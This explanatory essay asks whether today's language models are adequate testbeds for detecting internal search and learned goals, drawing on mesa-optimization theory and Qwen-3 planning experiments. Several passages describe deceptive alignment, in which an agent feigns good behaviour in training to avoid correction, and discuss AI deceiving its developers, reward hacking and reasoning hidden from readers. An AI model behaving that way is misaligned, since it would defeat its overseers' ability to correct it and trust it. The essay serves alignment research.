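# Whether present AI models are adequate testbeds for internal search that may emerge only later

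## Internal search, goals and the tools meant to find them

Internal search is computation inside a neural network that evaluates several candidate plans or answers and selects one. AI safety researchers care about it because the network must select by some criterion, and that criterion may differ from the one its developers intended. Researchers usually call this criterion an objective or a goal, and the two terms are interchangeable.

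Developers design the training process, but they do not write the algorithm it produces and mostly do not understand it, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output by examining its internals. Some of them hope to find a network's search process and read off the goal it serves, since a bad goal would be most dangerous when combined with capable search. But general-purpose search and coherent goals may appear only in more capable systems than researchers can study today, in which case tools that work on present models might fail when they are needed.

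### Four ways through a maze

Suppose a network has to get from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If it was trained on only one maze, it could store a fixed route, such as "left, left, right, straight on". That route would fail if a wall were moved to block it.

A heuristic is a learned shortcut that yields or guides a choice without working through the consequences. In a maze, one heuristic is to take the corridor that points most directly at the exit. This helps in mazes the network has not seen before, but it also leads into dead ends. With look-ahead, the network represents future steps along one route and uses them to choose the present step. For example, it turns left because the left-hand corridor opens towards the exit three junctions later. With search, the network represents several routes, compares where they end and takes the best.

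All four could produce the same turns in an easy maze, so the turns alone cannot show which one is at work. The difference between look-ahead and search is also easy to miss in experiments. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found look-ahead but did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the same network does.

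### Networks that optimize for something of their own

The standard vocabulary for the worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that do well on the base objective, the measure the developers chose. The resulting network may sometimes run a search of its own, which makes it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*). The criterion of its search is the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training and is not specified by a programmer.

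Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. A neural network is a mesa-optimizer when the algorithm it implements is a search. The term refers to the network itself, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues also use a maze to show how a network can learn the wrong objective. Every door in the training mazes is red, and the network earns a reward for reaching a door, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour and reward. The difference shows only when the network is in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. By then the network may be very good at finding paths, but use that skill to reach the red objects instead of the doors.

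Training does not catch the error because it acts on the objective only indirectly. In an idealised form, where the network always finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule for acting. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, while the network selects the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the left-hand formula only through the behaviour it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour get the same score.

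This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to tell the two apart. Imagine that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. A network whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. An observer could work out from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but a training process that selects networks only by their output would still favor neither.

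Deceptive alignment is a worse case. The network models the base objective but acts on it only to avoid being modified. Hubinger and colleagues give an example with five episodes, in which training can alter the agent only after each of the first two. The reward is for reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three. An agent with the wrong objective would therefore perform well in training.

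The example works only if the agent's objective extends beyond the next parameter update, the agent has a model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they expected them mainly in more advanced systems. The case for examining a model's internals does not depend on deception, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

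### General-purpose search

A routine that can only look for the exit of a maze is not much of a threat, but general-purpose search would be. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), describes it as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. In the maze, this would be a path-finder that accepts any starting point and any destination. General-purpose search need not solve every conceivable problem, but the same machinery has to serve many goals.

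That flexibility also lets a search divide a problem into smaller ones. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same sort of problem with a different destination. johnswentworth expects training to favour a search routine that can be reused this way, partly because it is compact.

People rarely plan by producing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, though many picture search as this kind of "babble and prune". Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries finds a free slot first and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without listing complete shopping trips. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, works similarly. In a maze, it builds up partial routes and uses a heuristic, such as straight-line distance to the exit, to decide which to extend. This heuristic comes from a simplified problem in which the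 walls are ignored, and it is useful for almost any destination in the maze.

Heuristics and search are often parts of one process, so a researcher who looks only for complete plans compared side by side could miss a search.

### Why "search" resists definition

Some alignment researchers distinguish selection from control. A selection process can try any candidate in its space and get feedback on how good each one is, and only its final choice counts. A control process gets a single path through the world. For example, a thermostat can switch the heating on when the room is cold, and a heat-seeking missile can keep correcting its course, without either having to generate alternatives.

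Mesa-optimizers, as Hubinger and colleagues define them, optimize by selection. Their definition therefore excludes a network that steers events powerfully, and perhaps badly, by control alone. A method that looks for search would correctly find none in such a network. The network might still do harm, though it would be less likely to do so through a planned betrayal.

In practice, search and control overlap. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, over a model of the world. Even a thermostat can be described as a very small search that chooses between "up" and "down". The distinction is even less clear in neural networks. In most language models, a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) has a fixed number of steps, so it can only approximate a search of unlimited length. That approximation may itself consist of heuristics.

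A broader definition does not help much, because familiar search methods have little in common. Babble and prune generates candidates at random and keeps the promising ones. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, keeps a single candidate and adjusts it a little at a time. Binary search starts with every option and discards half of them at each step. A definition that covers all of these, as well as searches that work backwards from outcomes or through intermediate points, has to be something like "a process that turns sets of options into new sets until it settles on one action". This is too broad to be useful for deciding whether a particular network searches.

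The definition of general-purpose search also seems too broad. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it appears to include matrix inversion, a fixed procedure that solves a whole class of curve-fitting problems. Sourbut would rather reserve the word "search" for algorithms that propose options and evaluate them. This narrower definition gives investigators something to look for, but they could overlook a process that finds good plans another way.

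Another response is to stop looking for search as a whole and look for its substeps. Candidates include:

- generating new options, or eliminating old ones
- evaluating options by giving each a score, or comparing them without scores
- modifying an option
- merging several options into fewer, or splitting them into more
- regrouping the options, or keeping them the same while the treatment of the input changes
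- selecting a subset, or the final choice.

These steps are easier to identify, and their appearance during training might give some warning that a fuller search is forming. But they can be ambiguous. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. An evaluation step also may not reveal a lasting goal, since a network might score its options by different criteria in different situations. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search involves enough structure to expect a coherent objective. They thought this assumption was reasonable, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

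### The tools

A language model produces one token, a word or piece of a word, in each forward pass. Nearly all present language models are transformers, networks whose layers read from a shared stream of numbers and add their results to it. The stream starts as the encoded input. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each input, while the network's parameters stay fixed after training.

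A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to later passes, so the model can take many more steps than a single pass allows. It can list ten options, rate them and pick one, all in writing. Anyone can read such a search, to the extent that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Interpretability tools are for studying what happens in the activations.

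Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a network. Researchers can take it apart and try to work out what each component does, or they can start with a concept and look for components that correspond to it. The second approach is quicker if the concept is clear, so the lack of a definition of search is a practical problem.

The second approach includes probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the exit of the maze lies to the left. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, because probes detect correlations.

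Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its components. Researchers run the network on one maze, then on a copy with a single wall moved. They take the component's activations from the second run, put them into the first, and let the run continue. If the network now picks a different turn, the component was carrying information that the choice depended on. The test depends heavily on the choice of second input. Jenner and colleagues chose small changes that altered the preferred output of a strong network but had little effect on a weaker one, so that the test would detect more than shallow heuristics.

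Steering changes what a model does by adding or amplifying a direction in its activations. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to such directions. Barez and colleagues cite one that can make a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, but they warn that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

A feature is a direction or other pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects behaviour. A feature circuit is a map of how features influence one another to produce an output. To make one, researchers usually train a simpler substitute for parts of the network, with units that are easier to interpret, and trace which units contribute to which. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for, so it could omit a mechanism that contributes to that behaviour.

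If researchers found a general-purpose search in a network, they might be able to change its goal. An earlier post by johnswentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed retargeting the search in this way. Researchers would find the network's own representation of something people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and rewire the search to take that as its goal. This would replace a wrong mesa-objective directly, though somebody would still have to choose the right target.

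One commenter doubted that an efficient search could be redirected so easily. The chess program Stockfish gets much of its speed from heuristics about which moves tend to win. If its goal were instead to end up with as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would no longer apply. johnswentworth, however, thinks most useful heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. If the commenter is right, a real search might still be hard to recognise as general-purpose, because much of its machinery would be specific to one objective.

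### What would make present models good enough

A detector is any method that examines a network's internals and reports whether search or a given objective is present. Researchers would most like to test detectors on a far more capable model with a bad goal and a powerful search, but such a model may not exist yet. They have to use current models instead, and whether those are good enough depends on three things.

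Whether present models are adequate testbeds depends partly on three questions. The first is whether search emerges late. If its substeps already operate in present models, researchers can study them now. The second is whether a detector developed on one model works on another that is larger, trained differently or built differently. The third is whether stand-ins can be used where present models lack the search or the goal in question. These stand-ins, often called "model organisms", are models that researchers build or choose because they search or have a known goal. A detector that works on them is useful only if the later system resembles them in the ways that matter.

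## Why general-purpose search might appear only in more capable models

The case for late emergence rests on four premises:

- Some problems of highly capable AI systems are absent from weaker ones.
- Training favours general-purpose search when tasks are varied enough to need it.
- On narrower tasks, or in a network with little room to run a search, heuristics do the job more cheaply.
- Once search appears, capabilities grow too fast for researchers to rebuild their tools.

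One can accept some of these and reject others. For example, search might arrive late but develop slowly, which would leave time to adapt the tools.

### Problems that weaker systems do not have

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) that a highly intelligent system has more options in the world than a less intelligent one, and probably more ways of thinking. Some problems may therefore not appear at safe levels of capability, or may return after an early fix seemed to remove them.

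One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that changes its behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence. If so, around half of these problems would first appear after this one, in systems that may already be deceiving the people who study them.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could produce some of these problems early, on purpose. That would help only if they predicted which problems were coming, created them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked when the problems arose on their own. Some problems may be impossible to produce early. For example, an AI faces a real decision about whether to overthrow its developers only once it expects to succeed. Yudkowsky thinks training against a toy version of that decision would produce fixes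 that fail in a superintelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, was less pessimistic in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He compared safety research on the AI systems of the time to studying human medicine using only lab mice, which he called "informative and important up to a point". He thought the problem was temporary, because systems with the relevant behaviour would exist by the time the danger was real. But companies might by then be copying and using those systems so quickly that researchers would have little time to study them. He therefore wanted better model organisms, including models deliberately trained to deceive. He was not certain at the time that researchers could train such models, but they have since done so.

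Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. He argues that developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to align a weak system and hope that the result survives a leap to a strong one. Researchers can also study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can go on to study the problems that appear later, which hardly matter otherwise because failing to solve deception is already fatal.

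Even so, Christiano thinks there may be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, based on the rate of past progress. Companies can also build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

His reply applies to search if partial forms of it appear in earlier models and resemble the finished form. Each generation of models would then be a reasonable testbed for the next. But all three writers are discussing AI risk in general, and none of them shows that search is among the problems that come late, which depends on what training produces.

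### Why training might favour search

If an algorithm depends on only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it. Many different parameter settings then implement the same algorithm, and johnswentworth argues that training is more likely to find it for that reason. In a simplified version, suppose that each parameter that matters has to fall within a fraction ε of its range. An algorithm that depends on k parameters then takes up a share of the parameter space of about

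$$V \approx \varepsilon^{k}.$$

With ε = 1/10, an algorithm that needs 20 parameters takes up ten billion times as much of the space as one that needs 30.

Search is the compact option only when the tasks are varied enough. A maze with 100 junctions allows 9,900 trips from one junction to another. A network could store a route for each, but a map of the maze and one path-finding routine would cover them all. If the network only has to make one trip, though, the stored route takes less space than the map and the routine. So the argument from compactness also gives a reason to expect no search in a network with narrow training.

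In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world often face situations they have never met and so cannot have memorised. When failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality rather than just a slight preference for it. Ruthenis sees a similar pressure in machine learning when developers do not repeat training examples, and suspects that human intelligence came from selection for coping with entirely new environments. johnswentworth agreed that the post had missed this point.

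Recursive search breaks a goal into subgoals, so it may need to accept many goals even when the network has only one. Suppose the exit of the maze is locked. The network has to find a key, then a door, then the exit, and a path-finder that can only look for exits can't find the key. A network rewarded only for leaving mazes might therefore still develop a routine that can find a path to any destination.

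Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, disputed the step about compactness. A common technique called weight decay keeps a network's parameters small as it trains, which means keeping down the sum of their squares,

$$\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2=\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

That differs from favouring the algorithm with the shortest description, because a long algorithm with small parameters might be favoured over a short one with large parameters. Vendrov also argued that if most of the language model GPT-3's parameters were free to vary, researchers should be able to make it 10 to 100 times smaller, but in 2022 he saw only about a twofold reduction before performance fell sharply.

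Lucius Bushnaq answered that even half the directions in parameter space being free would be a lot. Those directions need not line up with individual parameters, so researchers could not necessarily delete a parameter for each one. His calculations suggested that small parameters and short descriptions go together, because a network with fewer and smaller independent features sits in a broader region of good solutions, which training finds more easily. Part of this argument was still informal. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between small parameters and short descriptions would be decisive for him. The argument from compactness is therefore plausible, but it depends on an unsettled question about how networks learn.

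### A heuristic that works for any goal

The post's argument about heuristics did change Vendrov's mind. A practical search needs heuristics, and if a network had to learn a new set for every goal, general-purpose search would not be compact. johnswentworth answers that there are general methods for producing heuristics, the best understood of which is relaxation. Relaxation means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the original.

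In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest route from a point (x, y) to the destination (x_g, y_g) is a straight line of length

$$h(x,y)=\sqrt{(x_g-x)^2+(y_g-y)^2}.$$

The A* algorithm adds this estimate to the distance already travelled and extends the partial route with the smallest total. Suppose the entrance is at (0, 0) and the exit at (4, 3). One step east leads to (1, 0), with 1 unit travelled and about 4.2 to go, for a total of about 5.2. One step north leads to (0, 1), for a total of about 5.5, so the search tries east first. If a wall then forces that route south to (1, −1), its total rises to 2 + 5 = 7, and the search goes back to the northern route.

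Removing walls can shorten the best route but never lengthen it, so the estimate is never too high. A* will therefore always find the shortest route if there is one, even when the estimate first leads it in the wrong direction. To search for a different exit, the algorithm needs only new values for x_g and y_g.

A heuristic that works in one environment may not work in another. Straight-line distance does not help with moderating an online debate, one of johnswentworth's examples, though dropping constraints and then restoring them might. johnswentworth expects heuristics to depend less on the goal than on the environment, because an environment imposes the same constraints on many goals. Heuristics a network learns while pursuing some goals could therefore help with goals it has never pursued.

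This is also why johnswentworth thinks capabilities could rise rapidly when a system learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general-purpose heuristics. Suppose a network can estimate distances, recognise dead ends and recall the solutions to common subproblems. None of these abilities alone can find a route to an arbitrary destination. Once training produces a routine that can, that routine can use all of them, and performance could improve on many goals together. Researchers who examined the network shortly before that point would find plenty of heuristics but no general-purpose search. johnswentworth raises this only as a possibility, and the post gives no example of a network in which it has happened.

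### What fits into one forward pass

The transformer architecture makes some kinds of search difficult. The number of layers caps the steps in a forward pass, so if one round of proposing and evaluating plans takes 6 layers, a 60-layer network can complete at most ten rounds per pass.

Each layer also has its own weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs). A routine that runs in layers 1 to 6 is not available in layers 7 to 12 unless the network learns it again there. This weakens the argument from recursion, since a routine that calls itself saves space only if the network can store it once. Vendrov thought the argument held only for recurrent architectures, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Most language models don't reuse weights this way, although some newer ones loop through their layers.

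Comparing plans side by side has a similar drawback. A layer applies its weights once at each token position, so evaluating n candidates in parallel at one position requires n copies of the evaluation circuit. If one copy uses c parameters, n copies use about nc, so each additional candidate makes the search less compact.

A transformer needs far fewer weights to evaluate candidates that are spread through the text, because it applies the same weights at every token position. One copy of the evaluation circuit can assess each candidate where it appears, and a later position can compare the results. A written chain of thought allows more reuse, because the model runs the entire network again for each token it writes.

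Alex Mallen tested these differences in a one-day experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each question had a few lettered options, which each contained a short list of digits and a number giving a position in that list. The model had to choose the option with the largest digit at the stated position. For example, the relevant digit might be the last one in 3, 2, 1 for option A, the first in 2, 1, 3 for option B and the middle one in 2, 3, 1 for option C. Those digits are 1, 2 and 3, so C is correct.

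Mallen used three settings:

- In written search, the model explained its working before it answered.
- In internal search with the instructions first, the model read the instructions, then the options, and answered with a single letter. It could work out each value as it read the option.
- In internal search from memory, the options came before the instructions, and the model again answered with a single letter. It could not know what to work out until it had read all the options, so it had to do the whole search in the last few token positions.

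GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best with written search, and neither could search from memory. GPT-3.5-turbo also failed when the instructions came first, while GPT-4-turbo had some success.

This fits the argument about the resources search needs, but is weak evidence for it. Mallen also asked the models for the value of a single option, with nothing to compare. When the instructions came last, GPT-4-turbo struggled with that too, and did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. So its trouble with searching from memory may have come from looking up the values rather than comparing them. The experiment also covered only brute-force search, and Mallen did little to tune the prompts. Measurements of planning in models of different sizes are better evidence of what happens inside newer models.

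Based on these results, Mallen tentatively expected the most advanced search in transformers to come from written reasoning, at least with the training methods of the time. Developers might later train models to do much more search internally. Until then, written reasoning could delay internal search, because a model that can list and compare plans in writing has less need to do so in its activations.

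### Would specialised systems win?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems that matter would rely on general-purpose search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also argued that such search would be inefficient, because a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is generating those plans.

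johnswentworth thought this treated all search as brute force and left out algorithms such as A*. Shah answered that the heuristics in A* are specific to a setting and a goal, and would have to become more so in a more powerful system. After johnswentworth brought up relaxation, Shah distinguished two designs. In one, the network chooses a subgoal, sets it up as a search problem and passes it to a search subroutine. In the other, the whole network is a single search for one fixed goal. He saw no reason for the second kind of network to keep its heuristics general, since gradient descent could fill it with shortcuts for that one goal.

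johnswentworth mostly had the subroutine in mind. This puzzled Shah, who did not see what the objective of such a system would be, since the subroutine pursues whatever goal it receives. johnswentworth's answer was to look at the outermost call, the search that starts all the others. A detector would have to do the same. If it caught the subroutine at work in the locked maze, it might report that the network's goal was to find a key, and miss the goal that the key was for.

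Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this design and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He still expected systems to be much more tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor role. He also doubted that anyone could easily retarget the search in an adult human's brain, even with the ability to understand and edit it. johnswentworth thought this was basically possible, because people can take on all sorts of jobs, but he added that the result would be very unlike a normal human, since most people rely on stored habits most of the time.

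The commenter who gave the example of Stockfish, the chess program with heuristics specific to winning, went further, arguing that good heuristics multiply a system's speed, so a general algorithm cannot compete with a specialised one that has the same computing budget. The commenter compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and random sorting has to find the right one by chance, while quicksort typically needs only a few dozen comparisons.

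But quicksort will sort names alphabetically or files by date, depending on the rule it is given for comparing two items. It is specialised to the structure of the problem rather than to a particular goal, as johnswentworth expects most heuristics to be. Stockfish is a better example for the commenter, because its heuristics do depend on what counts as winning.

Another participant objected that highly specialised systems would not be general AI, and that general AI poses most of the risk. The commenter replied that a general system need not be equally good at everything. Humans can pursue almost any goal, but they are far better at some than others, and they often build a tool for a task instead of thinking harder about it. A general AI might do the same, so some of its most capable planning could take place in specialised programs outside the network, where a detector that reads the network's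 activations would miss it.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raises the possibility that networks would not be very dangerous if they never develop a search that can take new goals. This would hold only if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search, and a system with good enough heuristics in enough domains might be dangerous without it.

### Varied training and strategies that carry over

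Recent work on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, lends some support to the idea that variety favours general strategies, though it concerns reward-seeking rather than search. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Reward hacking instead means getting a high reward through actions the developers did not intend. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

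Reward-seeking can be useful in any environment that has a reward, just as a path-finder can work in any maze. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If these are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 environments, it has one chance. A strategy that works everywhere has 1,000 chances in both cases.

*Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate afterwards. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary is roughly a straight line, which means that the variety required follows a power law:

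$$D \propto p^{-a}.$$

Here p is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, D is the variety needed, and a is a positive constant.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. Arguments about why traits spread have been mostly qualitative, and these measurements give researchers a common way to test them.

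If varied training favours reward-seeking, it should also favour general-purpose search, since both would work across environments. But a model can reason about its reward in a written chain of thought, so reward-seeking would not show that varied training builds search in the activations, where the constraints of the transformer architecture apply.

In the toy model, reward-seeking has some probability from the start, and varied training makes it dominant. This suggests how a trait that seems to appear suddenly could have been present all along. If search spreads in the same way, a model might use it only occasionally for a long time and then come to rely on it within one training run. Researchers could look for the rare cases beforehand, if their tools were sensitive enough.

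### When search would appear, and how fast

Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear at about the same time, after a sharp gain in capability. He cites human evolution as a precedent. People had children much as natural selection favoured until late in their history, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, changed that. If search follows this pattern, there would be few signs of it in present models, and tools developed on those models could all fail at once.

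Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy, because people deliberately shape how AI systems learn. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding, in which breeders can watch each generation and correct what they see. He also considers sharp gains unlikely. On his view, search should improve a little with each generation of models, and a detector would need regular revision but would not have to be rebuilt from scratch.

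johnswentworth's argument ties the timing to the variety of the training tasks and to whether the architecture can express a search, so a larger model with the same narrow training need not search any more than a smaller one. Heuristics that serve many goals would come first, and general-purpose search might follow abruptly. Shah's position implies that it may never play a large part. Future systems would choose between a few plans that specialised heuristics had produced, much as present ones might, and researchers could study that now.

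The computational demands of the transformer architecture suggest that search should appear first in written reasoning, then across token positions, and last within a single position. It could spread gradually as networks gain layers and parameters, which give them room for more steps and more copies of an evaluating circuit. Switching to an architecture that reuses its weights could greatly speed this up, even without a larger model.

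Measuring models of different sizes could help distinguish these views. If the number of alternatives a model compares internally rises steadily with size, that would support Christiano's view. If it stays near one over a wide range of sizes, that would be consistent with both a sudden jump at larger sizes and Shah's view that models will keep relying mostly on heuristics.

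## How much planning present language models do internally

A language model can search in its written chain of thought, in its actions as an agent, or in its activations, and only the last of these is internal search. An agent searches by trying options out, for example by changing a program, running the tests and undoing the change if they fail.

Language models of late 2026 search well in writing and through their actions. They solve difficult problems with long written reasoning and complete large software tasks by repeated trial and correction. The dispute is about how much they plan in their activations, where the planning can't be read directly.

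A model may leave part of its reasoning out of the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a complete picture. But its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview argues that if the model does not write about a topic legibly, it has to reason about that topic within its forward passes, which limits how sophisticated the reasoning can be. When Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with paraphrases, the model did no worse, so it was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

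One way to express this limit is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the measure in 2026, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops it further. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers caps this depth, while a model that reasons in hidden states can perform many more steps in sequence before it writes anything.

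### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Lindsey's team found a "rabbit" feature that controlled the rhyme. When the team intervened on the planned word, both the end of the line and the words leading up to it changed. The model had therefore picked a rhyme before it reached the end of the line.

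Most earlier studies of latent planning (planning in a model's activations) had only shown that researchers could predict a model's later words from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen consider this too weak. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos does not take any planning. They propose two conditions instead:

- In forward planning, a representation at position n causes the model to output a particular word or concept at position n + k, where k > 1.
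- In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that makes the planned word fit.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" later, the first condition holds. The second probably does not, because the next word would be "is" for any capital.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) gives an example of the weaker kind of evidence. The researchers asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row, and tried to predict later guesses from the activations. Predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But as each sequence grew longer, the activations predicted the third guess ahead better, until they accounted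 for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the models settling on a plan as their own text accumulates. But a sequence that had fallen into a pattern would be just as easy to predict, and the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the guesses changed.

Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are stricter, but they still describe look-ahead. A model could meet both without ever comparing two alternatives.

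### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits in five Qwen-3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) to find out how planning changes with size. In one task, the models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit works roughly as follows:

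1. The description activates features for "accountant" by the time the model reads "is".
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" as an output.
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

All five models were good at choosing "a", the more common article, but they differed in how often they chose "an" when it was correct.

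| Parameters | Choice of "an" | Planning features when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, improving with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | Over 80% correct | Many active in both successes and failures |

The smaller models sometimes computed the answer but failed to use it early enough. In a similar task about dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

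Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the planning features cause the choice between "a" and "an". When they set those features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, the model chose "an" less often. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences that the model had got wrong, performance on "an" improved drastically. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default. Amplifying random features did not help.

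The researchers amplified the planning features again while holding the model's other features fixed, to test whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because it happens to point in nearly the same direction as that output. The benefit disappeared, and the change now did harm as often as good, so most of the effect must pass through intermediate features. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, though this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

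These results support the worry about late emergence, because a researcher who had only the two smallest models would have found almost no planning mechanism to study or use to build a detector. But the results also weaken the worry, because amplification worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models already had an early form of the mechanism, although it often failed to activate. A researcher could have found it there, before the models could do the task reliably, and then had a good idea of what to look for in the 14-billion-parameter model.

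The gradual improvement fits Christiano's expectation that such abilities develop over successive models. However, the models look ahead only a word or two, and the evidence comes from one model family. Nothing in the circuit shows the model comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

### How Qwen-3 models rhyme

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had the five Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

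The model writes rhyming couplets with very little planning. It starts the second line without much regard for the rhyme. As the line nears its end, features that signal a line ending become active and make the model attend to the last word of the first line. The model then copies that word's sound forward, which makes rhyming words more likely. This shortcut is good enough for most couplets.

The researchers tested both of their conditions by steering the models. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they rhymed only 60% of the time without steering. This shows that they plan ahead to some extent.

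Backward planning requires the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the models finish them while steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had prepared for that rhyme, it should have been more likely after them. It was about equally likely after both versions, so steering had changed the wording of the lines without making the new rhyme fit better.

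The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified features like these in simple prose stories, larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word, though the effect was sensitive to the strength of the amplification.

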